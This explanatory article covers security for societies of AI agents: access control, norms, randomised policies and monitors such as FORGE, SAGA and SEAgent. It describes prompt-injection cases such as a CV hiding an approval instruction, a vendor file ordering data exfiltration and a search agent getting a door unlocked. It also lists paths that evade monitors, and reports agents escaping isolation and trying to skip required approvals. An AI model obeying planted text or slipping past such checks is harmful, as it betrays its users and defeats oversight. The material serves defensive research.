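# Security policies, norms and randomised behaviour in societies of agents

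## What does it mean to secure a society of agents by policy?

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a task, without a person approving each step. When several agents share a computer network, a warehouse or a market, they can block one another, compete for the same resources, or be misused by outsiders. Securing such a group by policy means deciding in advance what its members may do and how they choose their actions, because nobody will watch every action. Designers have three main tools. Access control forbids certain actions, norms set out acceptable behaviour and attach consequences to breaches, and randomisation keeps an observer from knowing which action comes next.

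### Agents, principals and societies

Many of today's agents are language-model agents: a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, receives a task in ordinary words and carries it out by calling tools such as a web browser, a mail account or a command line. Whatever an agent does, it does on somebody's authority, and computer-security researchers call that somebody the principal. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability". It can be a person, a service or another agent. The part of its authority that a principal hands to an agent for a task, under stated conditions, is a grant. A company that lets an agent pay invoices below 200 euros from one account until Friday has made a grant, and the agent does not thereby acquire the company's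 other powers. (Usage varies. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent language-model systems, call every separately addressable participant a principal, whether or not anything acts on its authority.)

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a group of agents to count as a society. First, each agent has an objective, its own or its user's, that it can pursue even against the interests of other agents or the platform. Second, shared rules determine what the agents may do, what information they can see, how disputes are resolved and what happens after a violation. Third, the agents make the decisions, not the people who operate them. Fourth, there are enough agents, interacting for long enough, for patterns to arise that nobody could find by studying each agent alone. A planner, an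 executor and a reviewer that write code together are not a society by this definition, because they all serve one goal. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange are not one either, because they execute fixed strategies; Lee and colleagues would call that a society of trading firms. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has enough agents, but its public traces do not show how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users steer them. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet built an AI agent society in the full sense.

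That threshold suits the study of large populations, but security problems start with just two agents that have different owners and share one resource. For security purposes, an agent society can be several agents with their own tasks or owners, acting in a shared environment under common rules. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition: agents that coordinate autonomously on behalf of different people or organisations whose aims only partly coincide.

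A society of agents needs rules even when every member is honest. Chugh and colleagues had agents book half-hour meetings on behalf of professors and students. Each agent could use its own principal's calendar, and none had instructions on how to talk to the others. Booking a meeting between one professor and one student should take a handful of messages, but agents running on GPT-5.4 sent an average of 162 per run because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after the meeting was booked. When a professor's agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to arrange one group meeting with three or more teaching assistants through separate conversations, every run failed. This was partly because the agent couldn't see all its conversations together. Once it could, its success rate with seven assistants rose from zero to 90%. In a shared group channel, however, the agents talked over one another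 because they had no rule about who speaks when.

### Two senses of "policy"

In computer security, a policy is a set of rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, defines a security policy as constraints on actions and information flows that an authorised user, an administrator or an application's developer sets. An example is "Agents may read the system logs but not the customer records."

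In planning and machine learning, a policy (here called a decision policy) is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. The policy is written as π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, in *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006). If in every situation one action has probability 1, the policy is deterministic, and anyone who knows it and can see the situation knows what the agent will do.

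A security policy usually permits many actions, and the decision policy determines which one the agent takes. An agent can therefore obey every rule and still be easy to exploit if its behaviour is predictable. For example, a night guard may enter only the rooms he has keys for, but an intruder can plan around him if he enters them at the same minute every night.

### Four servers, three instruments

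*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De et al., 2026) describes a patrol agent that must choose one of four servers, A, B, C or D, to inspect on each request. An attacker observes the agent's behaviour and then attacks one server. The attack succeeds unless the agent is inspecting that server. Suppose several agents with different owners share this work.

Access control determines which files the agents may open. They need the logs on each server but should not open the payroll records stored beside them. This prohibition holds only if every request passes through a checkpoint outside the agent that the agent cannot bypass. Security engineers call this checkpoint a reference monitor. It works equally well whether the agent is honest, mistaken or under an attacker's control. But it can only refuse requests, so it has no effect on an agent that never visits server C and therefore makes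 no request there.

Norms cover that kind of failure. One norm might oblige the agents to inspect every server each day, and another might prohibit obstructing a peer, for instance by occupying a server's only maintenance connection. The agents may be able to break both, so a norm depends on being able to observe a breach, trace it to a particular agent, and impose a consequence that the agent or its principal would rather avoid. Chugh and colleagues propose using signed, tamper-evident records of conversations as evidence and having an institution revoke access as the consequence. A social law is the stricter case in which a designer fixes restrictions before the agents run and assumes that all of them obey.

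Agents can obey every permission and norm and still be predictable. If they inspect servers A, B, C and D in the same order every day, they respect the file permissions and fulfil their duty of daily inspection, but an attacker who has watched them can strike A while they are at B. Suppose an agent instead chooses each server at random. The attacker's best reply is to attack the server least likely to be inspected, which succeeds with probability 1 − min(p), where min(p) is the probability that the agent inspects that server. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, an attack on the last server succeeds 90% of the time. Equal probabilities remove the advantage of watching and reduce this to 75%, the lowest rate possible when the agent can inspect only one of the four servers at a time. Entropy, the usual measure of how evenly a decision policy spreads its choices, is highest when all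 choices are equally likely.

The draws must come from a random source that the adversary can neither read nor predict. The probabilities can be public, because an attacker gains nothing by learning that each server has a one-in-four chance of being drawn. But an attacker who obtains the random-number generator's seed can predict the whole sequence.

The instruments can also conflict. Suppose a single agent makes four inspections a day and has four servers to cover. If it chooses a server uniformly and independently at random for each inspection, it will miss at least one server on about 91 days in 100, breaching the norm that every server be inspected daily. If it instead visits each server once in a random order, it keeps the norm, but once it leaves a server, an attacker can safely strike there for the rest of that day. After the third visit, the attacker also knows which server the agent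 will visit last.

### What the adversary may know and do

An adversary is a party that observes the agents and tries to exploit or misuse what they do. A defence's quality depends on what the adversary knows and can access, and a threat model is a statement of those assumptions. Yang and colleagues say that a threat model for a multi-agent system should specify the adversary's position, capabilities and persistence, as well as which party and which property the defence protects. They distinguish four positions: control of content or services outside the system, access as an ordinary user, control of one or more member agents, and control of shared infrastructure such as a message router.

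An adversary can at least observe the agents. Paruchuri and colleagues had in mind drones patrolling a region in a humanitarian crisis, and agents that schedule inspections at ports and airports, facing opponents whose aims and abilities are unknown. They therefore assumed the worst case, in which the opponent knows both the agent's current situation, perhaps by eavesdropping on its sensors, and its decision policy, through long observation or espionage. An opponent who knows less will generally do less damage.

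These assumptions are plausible for language-model agents. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) examines models playing matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two hidden choices match and the other wins if they differ. An opponent could use relatively few observations of a model's choices to earn more than it would against ideal play. What it learns from one agent may also help it exploit agents it has never met, if they run on the same model with similar prompts.

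An adversary who cannot reach the agent's machine can still plant text where the agent will read it. This attack has been called prompt injection since 2022. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's language model to approve the candidate. The model should treat the CV as data to assess, but it receives the CV and its operator's instructions as one run of text and has no built-in boundary between them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes a visitor's input as a command, by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a complete fix. Attackers are already using prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI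 Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at AI assistants as well as at human readers.

In the four-server example, text planted in a log might persuade an agent to stay away from server C. The payroll records would remain closed, because the checkpoint's decisions don't depend on what the agent has read. But if the model itself picks the next server, the attacker can influence that choice, and well-chosen probabilities in the written policy no longer help.

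An adversary may also own one of the agents or take it over. Such an agent holds genuine permissions, so it can do harm through permitted actions. In one experiment by Chugh and colleagues, students' agents each asked a professor's agent about a single weekday, then pooled the answers to try to reconstruct the week's calendar. They did not always succeed, but in every run the professor's agent gave out availability and named the events on the calendar. In another experiment, one agent often stalled a group meeting by replying promptly with excuses, because no rule fixed how many participants were enough or who could postpone.

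The harm can also begin without an outsider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, error or a misaligned objective. It cites an incident in which agents under internal evaluation escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure, compromising systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

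### From programmed robots to language models

The problem of controlling agents programmed by different people is older than language models. In the early 1990s, Stanford's Gofer project planned to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed separately by members of the department. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, used the project to argue that no single programmer could control all the robots, especially as robots came and went. Letting everyone program freely and settle conflicts as they arose would not work either, since the robots might overload a central arbiter or have to negotiate at every step. They proposed conventions that every programmer would obey and could count on others obeying, such as keeping to the right of a path. Other researchers in the same decade worked on mobile agents, which are programs that move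 from one host computer to another, and on protecting agent and host from each other. Deliberate randomisation had entered the field by 2006, when Paruchuri and colleagues complained that it had received little attention. By 2012, when Jung, Kim and colleagues published *A survey of security issue in multi-agent systems*, access control and reputation had become central topics.

In most of those systems a programmer had written the agent's behaviour, so its purpose stayed fixed and a security policy could fit it. Phone apps still work this way. A developer declares in advance which permissions an app may need, and the user grants or refuses the sensitive ones. A language-model agent receives its task in a sentence or two, chooses its own steps, and often picks up further instructions from a web page or a tool's documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that security policies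 for such agents have to be specific to the task and change as the task develops. A person or program must then derive exact permissions from a loosely worded request before the agent acts on it.

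## How does an access policy decide whether an agent may act?

The reference monitor applies the security policy to each action separately. Suppose the patrol agent from the four-server example asks to open the payroll file on server C. The monitor intercepts the request and looks up the facts that the rules depend on, such as which agent is asking, on whose authority, and what kind of file it has requested. It then evaluates the rules. If they allow the action, the monitor forwards the request to the file system. Otherwise, it blocks the request and the agent gets an error message.

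*Enforcing Security in the AgentScape Middleware* (Quillinan, Warnier and colleagues, 2008) describes a security manager for AgentScape, a platform for agents that move between computers. The manager intercepts every call an agent makes to the platform and checks whether any of the agent's roles carries permission for that call. The administrator of a single computer and the administrator of the group of computers it belongs to can each write rules, and the agent may act only if both sets allow it. AgentScape refuses anything the rules don't explicitly permit.

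### Least privilege, complete mediation and three models of control

Saltzer and Schroeder stated two principles that still guide the design of such checks. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, so none bypasses the monitor. Least privilege means every program runs with only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage when a program misuses access it legitimately has.

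Access-control models differ in what the monitor looks up. Here is one rule of each kind for the patrol agent:

| Model | What the monitor looks up | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The agent's roles | Inspectors may read server logs. |
| Attribute-based | Properties of the agent, the resource and the circumstances | An agent may read a log if both belong to the same department and an inspection is due. |
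| Capability-based | A ticket that the agent presents | The holder of this ticket may read the log on server C. |

Role-based rules are easy to audit, but they give every agent in a role all of that role's permissions, whatever the agent's current task. Attribute-based rules can be much more specific, as long as the monitor has accurate facts about each attribute. A capability, as Saltzer and Schroeder defined it, is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may access the object named on it. The monitor doesn't need to know who the holder is, so a principal can hand over exactly one permission. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists recent systems for language-model agents that use each of these three approaches. For example, AgentGuard checks every tool call against rules about attributes, and CaMeL derives capabilities from the user's request.

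By the early 2000s, researchers had built languages for writing security policies for agents. Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003), in *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning*, compared KAoS, Rei and Ponder by writing the same rule in each. The rule allows professors to send students their final grades if the grades are encrypted and the institute's director has approved. KAoS described agents and actions in a shared vocabulary that programs could reason about. A component called a guard interpreted the rules, and an enforcer, which programmers had to write separately for each platform, blocked forbidden actions. Administrators also chose what happened when no rule applied. Tonti and colleagues call a system that permits the action in that case a democracy, and one that forbids it a tyranny. Ponder compiled its rules into Java code, which made them easy to deploy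 but impossible to change while the system ran. Rei could work out whether an agent had a right or a duty, but it could not stop an agent that ignored the result, so it offered little protection against malicious agents.

### Permission for an unfinished plan

A language-model agent often receives its grant before it knows which actions it will need. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant that must prepare a report from approved records and send it to a partner. It may discover only after opening the records that it needs another file or a different tool. A narrow grant could stop it from finding this out, while a wide one could let it do things nobody intended.

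The assistant may also have several ways to do the job. It could process the approved records on the user's own computer, or it could retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an online analysis service. Zhou and Zhang argue that the agent should look for a plan that meets the user's standard of quality and also satisfies

A(plan) ⊆ G,

where A(plan) is the set of permissions the plan requires and G is the set available under the current grant. In words, every permission that the plan requires must already lie within the grant.

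Suppose G contains three permissions: read the approved records, run programs locally, and email the summary to the partner. The local plan requires exactly these three, so it passes. The online plan requires permission to read the full dataset and to disclose it to another company. Neither permission is in G, so the plan fails.

Least privilege therefore has to start with the choice of plan. Removing unneeded permissions from the online plan alone would remove none, because that plan needs them all, even though the local plan would produce an adequate report with less disclosure. Sometimes neither plan is clearly better, for example when one reads sensitive files locally and the other sends less sensitive ones to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the user such trade-offs. If no adequate plan fits the grant, the agent can ask for a specific extension, offer a more modest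 result, or ask what the user meant. They also suggest granting permission in stages, so that the agent first gets enough access to explore, then uses what it learns to choose a plan.

Information the agent reads during a task can help it choose among the actions it is authorised to take, but shouldn't authorise new ones. If the user has authorised sending the report to "the partner's contact", the agent can use a trusted directory to establish that this is Alice. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would be a new disclosure, which someone with the authority to do so must approve.

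The condition compares sets of permissions, which don't show the order in which the agent uses them or why. An agent permitted to read internal files and send email stays within its permissions even when it reads a secret file and emails it to an attacker. To catch this, the monitor needs a record of what led up to the email.

### FORGE: rules that follow information

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE that keeps such a history. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event in an event graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later one it may have influenced. Because several agents can work at the same time, the graph orders two events only when one may have influenced the other.

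The rules are in Datalog, a logic language that computer scientists first developed for querying databases. In one example, an agent has to summarise a document from an outside vendor, and the document contains planted instructions to send internal data to an attacker. The rule that stops this is one line long:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

It blocks action a if a sends something outside the organisation, untrusted material has influenced it, and it carries sensitive data. Two more rules define "tainted". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, and it is also tainted if it depends on another tainted event. The second of these is recursive, meaning that it uses the term it defines, and so the label travels along any number of arrows. A matching pair of rules defines "secret". The labels then spread as follows:

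| Event | Tainted | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for a summary of the vendor's document | No | No |
| 2. The agent requests the document | No | No |
| 3. The file system returns it, planted instructions included | Yes, as untrusted input | No |
| 4. The agent requests an internal file | Yes, through event 3 | No |
| 5. The file system returns the internal file | Yes, through event 4 | Yes, as sensitive data |
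| 6. The agent tries to email an outside address | Yes, through events 3 to 5 | Yes, through event 5 |

Before event 6 takes effect, FORGE suspends it and waits until the graph contains everything the email depends on. It verifies the agent's credentials, adds the facts about the email and evaluates the rules. The result is a denial, so FORGE blocks the email. The agent receives an explanation, which lets it continue with the legitimate part of the task. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial takes precedence.

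FORGE can apply this rule without identifying the planted text as an attack or working out why the agent tried to send the email. The same agent could email a summary of the vendor's document to an outsider if it hadn't opened the internal file, because that email would be tainted but not secret. It could also send a secret file outside if it had read nothing untrusted. The rule leaves that decision to the user, and an organisation that wanted to forbid it would need another rule.

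The graph is deliberately conservative. FORGE can't determine which part of a conversation influenced a language model's output, so it treats all of it as an influence. Once an agent has read a single untrusted page, everything it writes later in that conversation counts as tainted. Superfluous arrows in the graph make FORGE block more than it needs to, but a missing one could let a leak through.

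Besides protecting secrets, rules about dependence can enforce security checks. Palumbo and colleagues also used one to stop a coding agent from publishing its work until a security scanner had passed every recent edit. A scan run before an edit doesn't count, because the graph shows that the scan's result can't depend on that edit.

### What happened when agents ran under FORGE

The largest security test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, office and messaging tasks with instructions planted in some of the tool results. Palumbo and colleagues used a GPT-4o agent and ran the whole benchmark five times for each defence, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs each time. Every row in the results below includes AgentDojo's built-in defence, which repeats the user's original request after each batch of tool results.

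| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The strict rules come from an earlier system called FIDES. They forbid any consequential action once the agent has untrusted text in its context, which prevents a lot of ordinary work, such as paying an invoice that the agent has to read first. The provenance rules instead check, for each action, whether the user asked for this kind of effect and whether the recipient or target comes from the user's request or a trusted record. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with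 the agent's choice.

Under the provenance rules, the agent completed almost twice as many ordinary tasks as under the strict rules, with about the same security. Its completion rate was still 21 percentage points lower than with the built-in defence alone. Selecting the tools in advance lowered the rate by only about 10 points and stopped most of the attacks, so FORGE is the better choice mainly where a successful attack would do serious damage. The benchmark used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and one fixed style of attack, so the comparison between defences is more informative than the absolute rates. The results don't show how FORGE would fare against an attacker who had studied its rules.

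AgentDojo also counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the forbidden calls. When Palumbo and colleagues left out attempts that FORGE had blocked completely, success under the provenance rules fell to 0.2%, or 10 of 4,745 attacked runs. All ten came from the same attack, which FORGE could not intercept because it gets the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer, without a tool call.

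A smaller experiment tested the rule from the blocked-email example, along with traditional rules based on clearance levels. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and the planted text posed as a mandatory compliance audit. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing in any of three configurations and completed the legitimate task every time. The sample was small, with five trials per configuration.

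Access rules can also prevent ordinary mistakes. In τ²-Bench, agents handle customer-service requests for an airline and a shop, each with a long list of business rules. Palumbo and colleagues ran 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the agents had the rules in their instructions, and in half the runs FORGE also enforced a Datalog version of them. Enforcement raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop.

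Blocking actions raised success because the agents could then correct themselves. For instance, FORGE stopped them from cancelling ineligible reservations or adding luggage the customer hadn't requested. On the airline tasks where it blocked something, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. Where it blocked nothing, success was 84.8% with or without it. The benefit depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved most on the airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini rarely broke the rules there and fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, probably by chance.

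τ²-Bench mostly checks the final state of the database, so these scores don't measure obedience directly. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials still received full marks.

The last test involved several agents with different permissions. MALADE is a system for pharmacovigilance, the study of drugs' side effects, in which five specialised agents work out whether a type of drug affects a given health outcome. One of them retrieves drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the rules required it to get a supervisor's approval in each new session. The system ran on GPT-4.1 and answered three questions five times each. It made 40 unauthorised requests to the FDA database without FORGE and none with it, and answered all 15 correctly either way. FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4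 to 67.3 seconds, because agents still tried to skip the approval and then had to go back for it.

That result shows that FORGE can enforce a procedure across several agents. It is weaker evidence that FORGE can protect secrets, because the drug labels are public. The approval was also easy to get, because FORGE's error message included an instruction to keep asking until the agent succeeded.

FORGE itself adds little delay. With 32 agents running at once, the monitor's median decision time was 0.19 milliseconds. Most of the extra time in these tests came from agents retrying after a refusal.

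### Actions the monitor never sees

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the rules deny will never execute, provided that the monitor intercepts every action the rules cover and receives accurate facts. The first condition, complete mediation, is hard to achieve with an agent that can write and run its own programs. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several common agent frameworks, as well as web requests made through two popular Python libraries. It does not intercept network connections that a program opens in other ways.

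Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure how large such gaps are. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs for placing a control, then worked out which paths each design would check. The designs range from no control, through gateways between the agent and its tools and checks inside the agent's own program, to checks in the operating system's kernel, which handles all access to files and the network.

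Five paths escape every design outside the kernel:

- A tool inside the agent's program opens a file or a connection directly.
- The agent sends traffic through a helper program on the same computer.
- It hands a job to a scheduler, which runs it later.
- It starts a background process that continues after the tool call has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back to the agent.

Combining several controls outside the kernel doesn't close these gaps, because none of them observes these paths. A control in the kernel could observe 13 of the 15, but it would detect only that a process had opened a particular file or contacted a particular address. It couldn't identify which tool the agent was using, so it couldn't apply a rule about what the user had asked for.

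Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis by replaying 15 fixed actions on real systems, without a language model, and comparing each control's log with an independent record from the kernel. Together, a gateway and the agent program's own permission checks covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections, took effect unchecked every time. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, because it monitored only certain kinds of kernel event. In another design, a network filter that blocked direct outgoing connections stopped both of the agent's attempts to make one. The filter did not evaluate any rule about the agent, so it would add little overhead to a monitor like FORGE.

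The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the analysis relies on reasoning about designs. That includes the assessment of FORGE, which Toyoda and colleagues classified from its documentation as a control inside the agent's program. By their analysis, such a control is certain to check only five paths. This may slightly underrate FORGE, because they mark direct network connections as unchecked for this type of control, but FORGE intercepts those made through the two Python libraries. guardscope also measures only whether an action reaches a control, not whether the control makes the right decision.

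### Who writes the rules

A monitor enforces the rules as written, including their mistakes. In three AgentDojo runs without the built-in defence, an attacker got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris although the user had set a price limit. The handwritten provenance rules allowed the booking because the hotel was in a trusted catalogue, the dates were right, and the rules didn't check prices. Similarly, the handwritten airline rules require the customer's confirmation before a booking, but accept a confirmation from any point in the conversation, even one about a different reservation.

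An agent can also exceed a correct rule if the credential it receives permits more than the rule does. Zhou and Zhang describe a grant that lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records the grant correctly, but then issues the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail server accepts that permission as valid and would deliver anything to anyone. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang require that the credentials and checks allow only effects that the approved policy permits.

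Writing rules by hand is slow, and each of the τ²-Bench policies needed several dozen, so Palumbo and colleagues tried having a language model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog. They produced five translations and tested each on three new tasks, with five trials per task. Agents under the handwritten rules succeeded in all 15 trials. Agents under two of the translations did too, but those under the worst succeeded in only 10. The average success rate across the five translations was 89%.

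Seven of the eight failures involved the same task, in which FORGE blocked a legitimate cancellation. When a customer is relying on travel insurance, the airline accepts certain reasons for cancelling, such as illness. The faulty translations required an accepted reason for every cancellation, or required the customer to confirm it in their latest message.

The translation process included a check that should have caught such errors. A language model judged recorded decisions against the original text, and the Datalog rules had to agree with it on every one. The rules passed, but the recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, all forbidden, so a rule that refused every cancellation would also have passed. Model-written rules therefore need testing on actions they should allow as well as on ones they should block. The same model also did both the translating and the judging,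 so it could have misread the text the same way both times.

Translating an existing policy is easier, because people can review the result before any agent runs. Other systems derive new rules for each task. Conseca generates them from context the designer has marked as trusted, and DRIFT plans a sequence of tool calls and limits on their contents, which it can revise as the task proceeds. This approach suits agents whose requests are hard to predict, and it can keep permissions much tighter than a fixed policy meant to cover every task. But nothing guarantees that the generated rules match what the user wanted, so Palumbo and colleagues require the rules to be in place before the agent starts.

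If a model could draw on a web page or an incoming email when writing access rules, anyone who planted text there could influence the rules. Conseca avoids this by restricting what the model may read. The same problem arises each time rules change during a task, so Progent, another monitor for tool calls, requires approval before its rules become more permissive.

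## What happens to permissions when agents act through one another?

A group of agents can do something nobody authorised even when a monitor has approved every action under correctly written rules. This happens when an agent that lacks a permission gets another agent to use the permission for it. Security researchers call the second agent a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* took the idea from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler, the program that translates source code, could write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

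According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. If the user has to give the compiler a capability for the output file, that capability both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so a user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over.

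*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the problem with a smart lock. It defines privilege escalation as any agent action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. In its example, a user installs an outside developer's search agent, which has hidden instructions to get the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent can't operate the lock, so it broadcasts a request, and the smart-lock agent opens the door. A search agent without hidden instructions can cause the same result after reading a web page with planted instructions.

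If one agent may send messages and another may unlock a door, the first can ask the second to unlock it, and checking each agent separately will show no violation. The request is in ordinary words with no capability attached, so the lock agent can't tell whose authority is behind it.

### Identity and credentials that only narrow

The first step is to link each agent to a principal. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) does this with digital signatures. A person registers with a central service called the Provider, which confirms their identity through an outside service. The person then signs each agent's network address and public keys, and the Provider adds its own signature. Any other agent can verify both signatures to find out who is responsible for the agent, but the signatures don't show what the agent is permitted to do.

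For that, an agent needs a credential that carries the limits of its grant, and those limits have to survive when it delegates part of the work. Among the designs that Zhou and Zhang review, CAPMAS uses Macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict but nobody can widen. Suppose a coordinator may read the logs on all four servers and wants another agent to read only those on C, until noon. The tokens carry these check values:

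t₀ = H(k, "read server logs")
t₁ = H(t₀, "server C only")
t₂ = H(t₁, "until noon")

H is a keyed hash function, easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and k is a secret key that only the log service has. The coordinator adds the two restrictions and passes on t₂, but not t₀ or t₁. The recipient can add a further restriction, but can't remove one, because that would require an earlier check value. The log service uses k to recompute the chain, then checks that the request meets every restriction.

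Narrowing alone doesn't prevent a confused deputy, since the lock agent still has its own credential for the door. It helps if the lock agent has to act on a credential that came with the request, as in Hardy's solution. Somebody also has to choose the restrictions. Some designs leave this to a language model, which compares the task with the available permissions. The cryptography then protects the model's choice even if it was wrong.

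### SAGA: permission to make contact

SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from permission to make requests of it. Each user writes a contact policy for their agent, consisting of patterns and budgets. One rule might give every calendar agent at a company 10 one-time keys, while a more specific rule gives Alice's calendar agent 15. The most specific matching rule applies.

When agent B wants to contact agent A, it applies to the Provider. If A's contact policy allows it and B has budget left, the Provider gives B one of A's one-time keys and reduces the budget by one. The two agents use this key and B's long-term key to compute a shared secret. A then encrypts a token with that secret and sends it to B. The token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. B attaches it to each request, and A checks that it belongs to B, hasn't expired and hasn't reached its request limit.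 The Provider takes no part in these exchanges.

With a budget of 10 keys and tokens good for 50 requests each, B can make at most 500 requests before A's owner has to renew B's access. Smaller numbers limit the damage if an attacker takes over B, but B must return to the Provider more often. A's owner can also block B, which stops the Provider from issuing further keys. A token that B already holds still works until it runs out or A rejects it.

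SAGA controls who may talk to whom and how often, but not what they ask for. The lock's owner could leave the search agent out of the contact policy. But if the two agents had a legitimate reason to talk, SAGA would let through the request to unlock the door.

It also depends on an honest Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls parts of the Provider can issue extra keys to agents that should have none, or register users without checking who they are. Running several copies of the Provider that must agree on each decision prevents such attacks as long as enough copies are honest, but cuts throughput to about 1% of SAGA's for the most common requests. Monitoring the Provider's logs preserves about 95% of the throughput, and having auditing agents send it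 test requests preserves about 85%. Both methods detect most kinds of misconduct but don't prevent it.

### SEAgent: rules about the whole chain

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues propose, bases each decision on the chain of interactions that led to an action. It is a form of mandatory access control, in which no agent can waive the system-wide rules. Like FORGE, it keeps a graph. The nodes are the users, agents, tools and databases involved in a request, and the arrows show information passing from one to another. Each agent, tool and database also has fixed labels. An agent is labelled "trusted" or, if nobody has verified it, "unfiltered". One of a tool's labels gives the sensitivity of its action.

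A rule consists of a pattern of arrows, a condition on the labels, and a response, which is to allow the action, deny it or ask the user. The rule against confused deputies has the pattern `agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B`, where the asterisk stands for whatever lies in between. SEAgent denies the action if A is unfiltered and B's sensitivity is anything but low. In the smart-lock example, the graph contains this chain:

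search agent → smart-lock agent → UnlockDoor

The search agent is unfiltered and UnlockDoor is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call, even though the agent making it is trusted.

After each request, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' working context so that a web search doesn't count as an influence on every later task. When a new request needs earlier material, a memory component retrieves it along with the record of where it came from. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, so an attack that the rule writers didn't foresee would get through.

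On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded against an undefended agent in 39.1% of cases, against an earlier defence called IsolateGPT in 0.8%, and against SEAgent in none. Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure how often SEAgent blocks legitimate work. SEAgent wrongly blocked no tasks involving one or two tools, and two (5.1%) of those involving three or more. Both blocked tasks had used Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it "trusted" in practice, but that would exempt a source that almost anyone can edit.

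API-Bank may understate how much useful work SEAgent prevents. SEAgent's main rule against prompt injection blocks most consequential actions after an agent has read unfiltered outside material. Under similar strict rules, FORGE's agent completed only a third of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, and Ji and colleagues don't report how many of those tasks SEAgent's agents completed.

The evidence on groups of agents is even thinner. Because they lacked a large benchmark, Ji and colleagues tested the confused-deputy rule only on the smart-lock example. They also ran teams of five and nine agents on mortgage and travel tasks, where overall success rose from 52.5% to 63.1% and from 72.0% to 74.2%. But these runs left out the labels and rule enforcement, so they don't show how the rules affect performance.

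### Checking agents that nobody can inspect

The quality of SEAgent's labels depends on how well someone knows the agents. If an agent runs on another company's model, outsiders may be able to check only its messages. In *ATC*, Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) give each agent a role contract that lists what it must and must not do. For example, a verifier may question a result but not draw up a new plan.

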